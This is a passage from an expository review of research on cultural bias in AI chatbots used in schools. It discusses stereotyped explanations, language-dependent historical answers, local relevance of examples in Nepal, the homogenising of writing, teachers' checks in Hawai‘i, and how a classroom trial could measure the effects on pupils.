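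Standardising also hides differences between groups, because it subtracts each group's average. In the selection task, the average level was often lowest for pupils described by their national origin. This difference may be the result most relevant to culture, since it suggests that models gave pupils easier texts when the prompt mentioned their origins.

The content of the explanations is easier to judge. When explaining border security, GPT-4o suggested that a Hispanic student might have a personal connection to the topic, but it did not suggest this for any other ethnic group. All the models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English. To explain exchange rates, GPT-4o used apples and oranges for a low-income student and international investments for a high-income one. Real users rarely state a student's ethnicity or income as bluntly as these prompts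 did. Weissburg and colleagues point out that models can infer such traits from names and writing, but their experiment did not test this.

### One country's history in four languages

Pupils in the same class may also get different accounts of the past if they ask in different languages. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, put 14 disputed statements to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian, after consulting a historian of the Middle Ages on the wording. The models answered yes or no, gave a rating from 1 to 10, and wrote a short essay, which another model rated.

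The answers in all four languages were nearly the same on some statements, including one on the Antonescu regime's responsibility for crimes during the Holocaust in Romania, but differed on others. The Hungarian answers often departed from the overall consensus on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918, a subject on which Romanian and Hungarian accounts have long conflicted. The Russian answers differed most on whether Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable".

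The researchers conclude that models reproduce the national narratives in their training text for each language. This is plausible, but they did not examine or change that text. Words such as "predominantly" and "irrefutable" are also open to interpretation and may be stronger in one language than in another. Even within a single language, a model gave the same yes-or-no answer in all four runs only 75–81% of the time, depending on the language. Two pupils asking the same question in Romanian could get opposite answers, and a teacher comparing one Romanian answer with one Hungarian answer could mistake random variation for a national bias.

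Models also often gave a numerical rating that did not match their yes-or-no answer. An essay could present both sides of a dispute better than either short format, but the researchers mainly rated how strongly each essay supported the statement. A high score does not show whether the essay explained the other side's case.

### Local examples in mathematics and science

*Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions from Nepal's approved science and mathematics textbooks for grades 5 to 10. People who knew the curriculum marked each answer as pass or fail on seven criteria. For contextual relevance, an answer passed if its examples would be familiar to pupils in Nepal, and failed if they were Western or generic.

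| Model | Local relevance | Clarity | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 90.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 90.1% | 97.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 77.5% | 95.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 failed more often on clear explanation than on local relevance. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed on relevance in just under 20% of its answers, though the study's summary puts this at over 20%. In grade 5 mathematics it failed 39% of the time, with examples that used US dollars or otherwise did not suit Nepal. The pass rate of 0.6129 matches 19 passes out of 31, so this result may come from only a few dozen answers. If there were 31, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 56%.

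A model could pass some questions by repeating local details they already contained, which makes the high scores less impressive. One sample question asks for an explanation of photosynthesis with plants from the Terai, Nepal's southern lowlands, and another gives a loan in Nepalese rupees. The low scores are also ambiguous, because a purely abstract explanation fails just as one about an American holiday does, although only the second replaces a local setting with a foreign one.

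A local reference can be a stereotype. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed teachers in Hawai‘i a mathematics puzzle that a chatbot had written for fifth-graders in Honolulu, in which a girl called Malia picks pineapples with her friends. The puzzle has a local setting and a local name, so it would probably pass a simple check for local content. But several teachers objected that pineapples do not represent them, and the fruit is associated with the colonisation of the islands. They would have preferred taro, which is part of their pupils' lives.

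The teachers in Hawai‘i and the explanations that Weissburg and colleagues collected both suggest that cultural references can help pupils but can also stereotype them. A class in Kathmandu will generally benefit from prices in rupees, because everyone there uses them. But assuming that a Hispanic pupil has a personal interest in border security attributes an experience to that pupil because of a label. A test that only rewards cultural references would encourage both kinds of reference.

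### Writing with suggestions

The best evidence that a model can change what people write about their own culture comes from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which gave Indian and American writers suggestions from GPT-4o. The experiment studied adults rather than schools. Their average age was 33 in the Indian group and 36 in the American group, and 85% of the Indians had a university degree. The occupations listed for both countries include "student", but the researchers do not say how many students took part.

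They measured the essays' similarity by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The statistical tests treat thousands of pairs as separate observations, but each essay appears in many pairs, so the result is less certain than the tests imply.

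A second test used software trained to guess each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% when the writers had suggestions. For the email requesting leave, which was not about food, festivals or famous people, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The suggestions therefore seem to have affected writing style as well as choice of subject. Grammar correction probably does not explain the change, because the suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both countries.

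There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite festival was always Christmas, yet 12.5% of Indians wrote about Christmas without suggestions and 13.9% with them. For food, the first suggestion was always pizza or sushi. No Indian chose sushi without suggestions, and three did with them. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44% with suggestions, but the groups were so small that this could easily be chance.

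The researchers also compared how people described the same festival. One participant without suggestions wrote about Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, wrote of family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". However, a participant writing with suggestions about Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, still described the morning bath, the prayers and the special dish for the deities in detail.

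The suggestions saved the Indians about 35% of their time and the Americans about 30%, which was not a significant difference. But the Americans gained more speed from each suggestion they accepted. A pupil who finds writing in English difficult might reasonably accept more general descriptions in return for the time saved. It matters more to teachers whether the pupil would still describe Diwali in general terms after the suggestions stopped. The experiment does not show this, because nobody who had suggestions wrote another essay without them.

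### What a teacher can check

In March 2025, Zhao and colleagues ran four workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on O‘ahu. Public schools in Hawai‘i have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and 15 of the teachers already used AI in their work. Half of the group had personally seen biased AI answers when using the tools for education. They described five kinds of problem:

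- mistakes, such as mixing up two traditional stories about Maui
- superficial content, such as the pineapple puzzle
- Western accounts of history that leave out Hawaiian perspectives
- too little diversity, as in pictures of classrooms where every child looked Polynesian
- Hawaiian culture as something from the past.

The third problem is the closest to erasure. ChatGPT's answer about Captain Cook mentioned his welcome, growing tensions and his death in 1779, but omitted his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief of the island of Hawai‘i and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of people. A pupil could find no error in the answer and still misunderstand why Cook died.

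Teachers in one workshop also missed problems. They saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle, and they had never heard of the *‘ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they could not tell that a generated picture of one was wrong. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop expected that many new arrivals from the mainland would use such material without questioning it.

The teachers proposed tools to trace sources, show which perspectives an answer includes, and flag problems. Traditional stories have several legitimate versions, so unlike an ordinary citation, the source-tracing they wanted would show who had told a story and who had taught that person. The researchers combined these ideas into a design in which less experienced teachers could pass doubtful answers to someone with more cultural knowledge. The community would control the records, because some teachers feared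 that outsiders would misuse them. The researchers did not build or test the tool, and workshop participants did not agree on who should run it.

A teacher could make a small question set from the curriculum. For each topic, the teacher would first list the people, events and viewpoints that a good answer should include, and then ask the chatbot about the topic in the words and languages pupils use. The list has to come first because a fluent answer makes it easy to overlook what is missing. Repeating each question would distinguish regular omissions from random ones.

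Even a short set can find a common problem. If a fault appears in a share *r* of answers, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10 answers | Chance of seeing it in 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |

A teacher who checks ten answers would almost certainly find a fault as common as Kimi K2's in grade 5 mathematics, but would probably miss one that occurs in 5% of answers. If a teacher checks 14 answers and finds nothing wrong, a fault could still affect up to about 19% of all answers, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19).

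These calculations assume that the teacher recognises the fault, but the workshops showed that teachers sometimes miss it. In those cases, a second reader from the community would help more than extra questions. A set of single answers cannot show whether pupils' essays are becoming more alike. Checking also takes time, and some of the teachers in Hawai‘i already felt they had to verify every answer from a tool meant to reduce their workload.

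### Group discussion, prompts and regional models

Another approach is to have students discuss a subject before they consult a model. Qadir and Khan (2026), in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, tried this with engineering students in Qatar, of whom 140 answered a survey. In two 50-minute classes, groups first wrote and sorted their own questions. They then asked a chatbot to summarise several perspectives, analysed the subject themselves, and asked the chatbot what they had missed. The aim is for students to recall local knowledge before they see the model's framing of the subject, and to have something to compare its answer with.

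Half of the students preferred group work with AI, and 29% preferred to use AI alone. One student noticed that ChatGPT's examples of internet shutdowns included Iran and Turkmenistan but not Gaza, which is the kind of omission the method should help people find. But Qadir and Khan did not count how many omissions the groups found, and they had no comparison group that consulted the chatbot first, so they argue that the method helps with cultural bias without having measured it. The benefit also depends on someone in the group knowing the missing fact, which is less likely among ten-year-olds than among university students.

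Developers can also instruct the model to include more cultures. *Toward Inclusive Educational AI* (2025) scored four models on how evenly their answers covered different cultural perspectives. The average score was 3.25% by default and 19% with an instruction to be inclusive. A system in which several copies of GPT-4o each represented a different culture, and then combined their answers, scored 98%. The design nearly guarantees a high score, since the system assigns the cultures before anyone asks a question. Even coverage also doesn't suit every lesson. For example, a class studying the Hawaiian monarchy needs a good account of Queen Lili‘uokalani more than brief perspectives from many cultures.

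A country could instead use a model built for its own languages, but results so far are disappointing. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared six models built for Indian languages with global models, using national surveys and questions that people had checked for cultural accuracy. The Indian models matched Indian values and practices no better than the global ones, and sometimes worse. Changing the prompt helped little.

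The study attributes this to Western material in the models' initial training text, whose influence later training on small or translated local collections did not overcome. Acharya and colleagues cite the study as evidence that regional models keep the norms of the models they are built on. A direct test would compare each regional model with its own base model. For a school, a model's good Hindi or Tamil does not guarantee good local content. Kimi K2's results in Nepal likewise give no reason to expect a model from one Asian country to suit another country.

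### The missing evidence on pupils

Most of these studies examined what models wrote, and none measured whether pupils' values or knowledge of their own culture changed. Vassel and colleagues expect harm partly because brief reminders of a stereotype affected people's interests or test results in psychological experiments, but those experiments did not use chatbot stories. Weissburg and colleagues leave long-term effects to future research. A teacher in Zhao and colleagues' study in Hawai‘i said that pupils believe whatever they read, which is a reasonable worry from someone who knows them, but the study did not test any pupils.

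The large trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 measured attainment. A rise in mathematics scores does not show whether pupils learned more or less about local life, or whether they began to think of their own festivals as exotic or their own history as a minor part of someone else's.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Pupils who learn about Diwali from their grandparents may ignore a bland paragraph about it, while pupils with no other source may take the paragraph as complete. AI could improve on existing materials. Teachers in Hawai‘i complained that standardised tests mention snow days and basements, which their pupils have never encountered. A chatbot given careful instructions might write better questions. A fair evaluation would compare AI materials with the textbook or worksheet that a class would otherwise use.

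A suitable trial could randomly assign classes to lessons from a chatbot's plans, lessons from the same plans revised by a local expert, or their usual lessons. Researchers would test pupils' knowledge of local history before the lessons, soon afterwards and several months later. They would also ask pupils to write a short piece without AI, to see whether any change in style or content had lasted.

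The trial would need many classes, because pupils who share a teacher and a lesson tend to have similar results. If each class has *m* pupils and the correlation between classmates' results is *ρ*, the number of pupils has to increase by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 25 pupils per class and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 5.8, so 1,000 pupils in 40 classes would provide about as much information as 172 unrelated pupils. Measuring values would be harder than measuring knowledge. A pupil who has just had a lesson on independence may repeat its language in a questionnaire without thinking any differently about family duty, so researchers would also need to examine pupils' choices and the reasons they give some time after the lesson.
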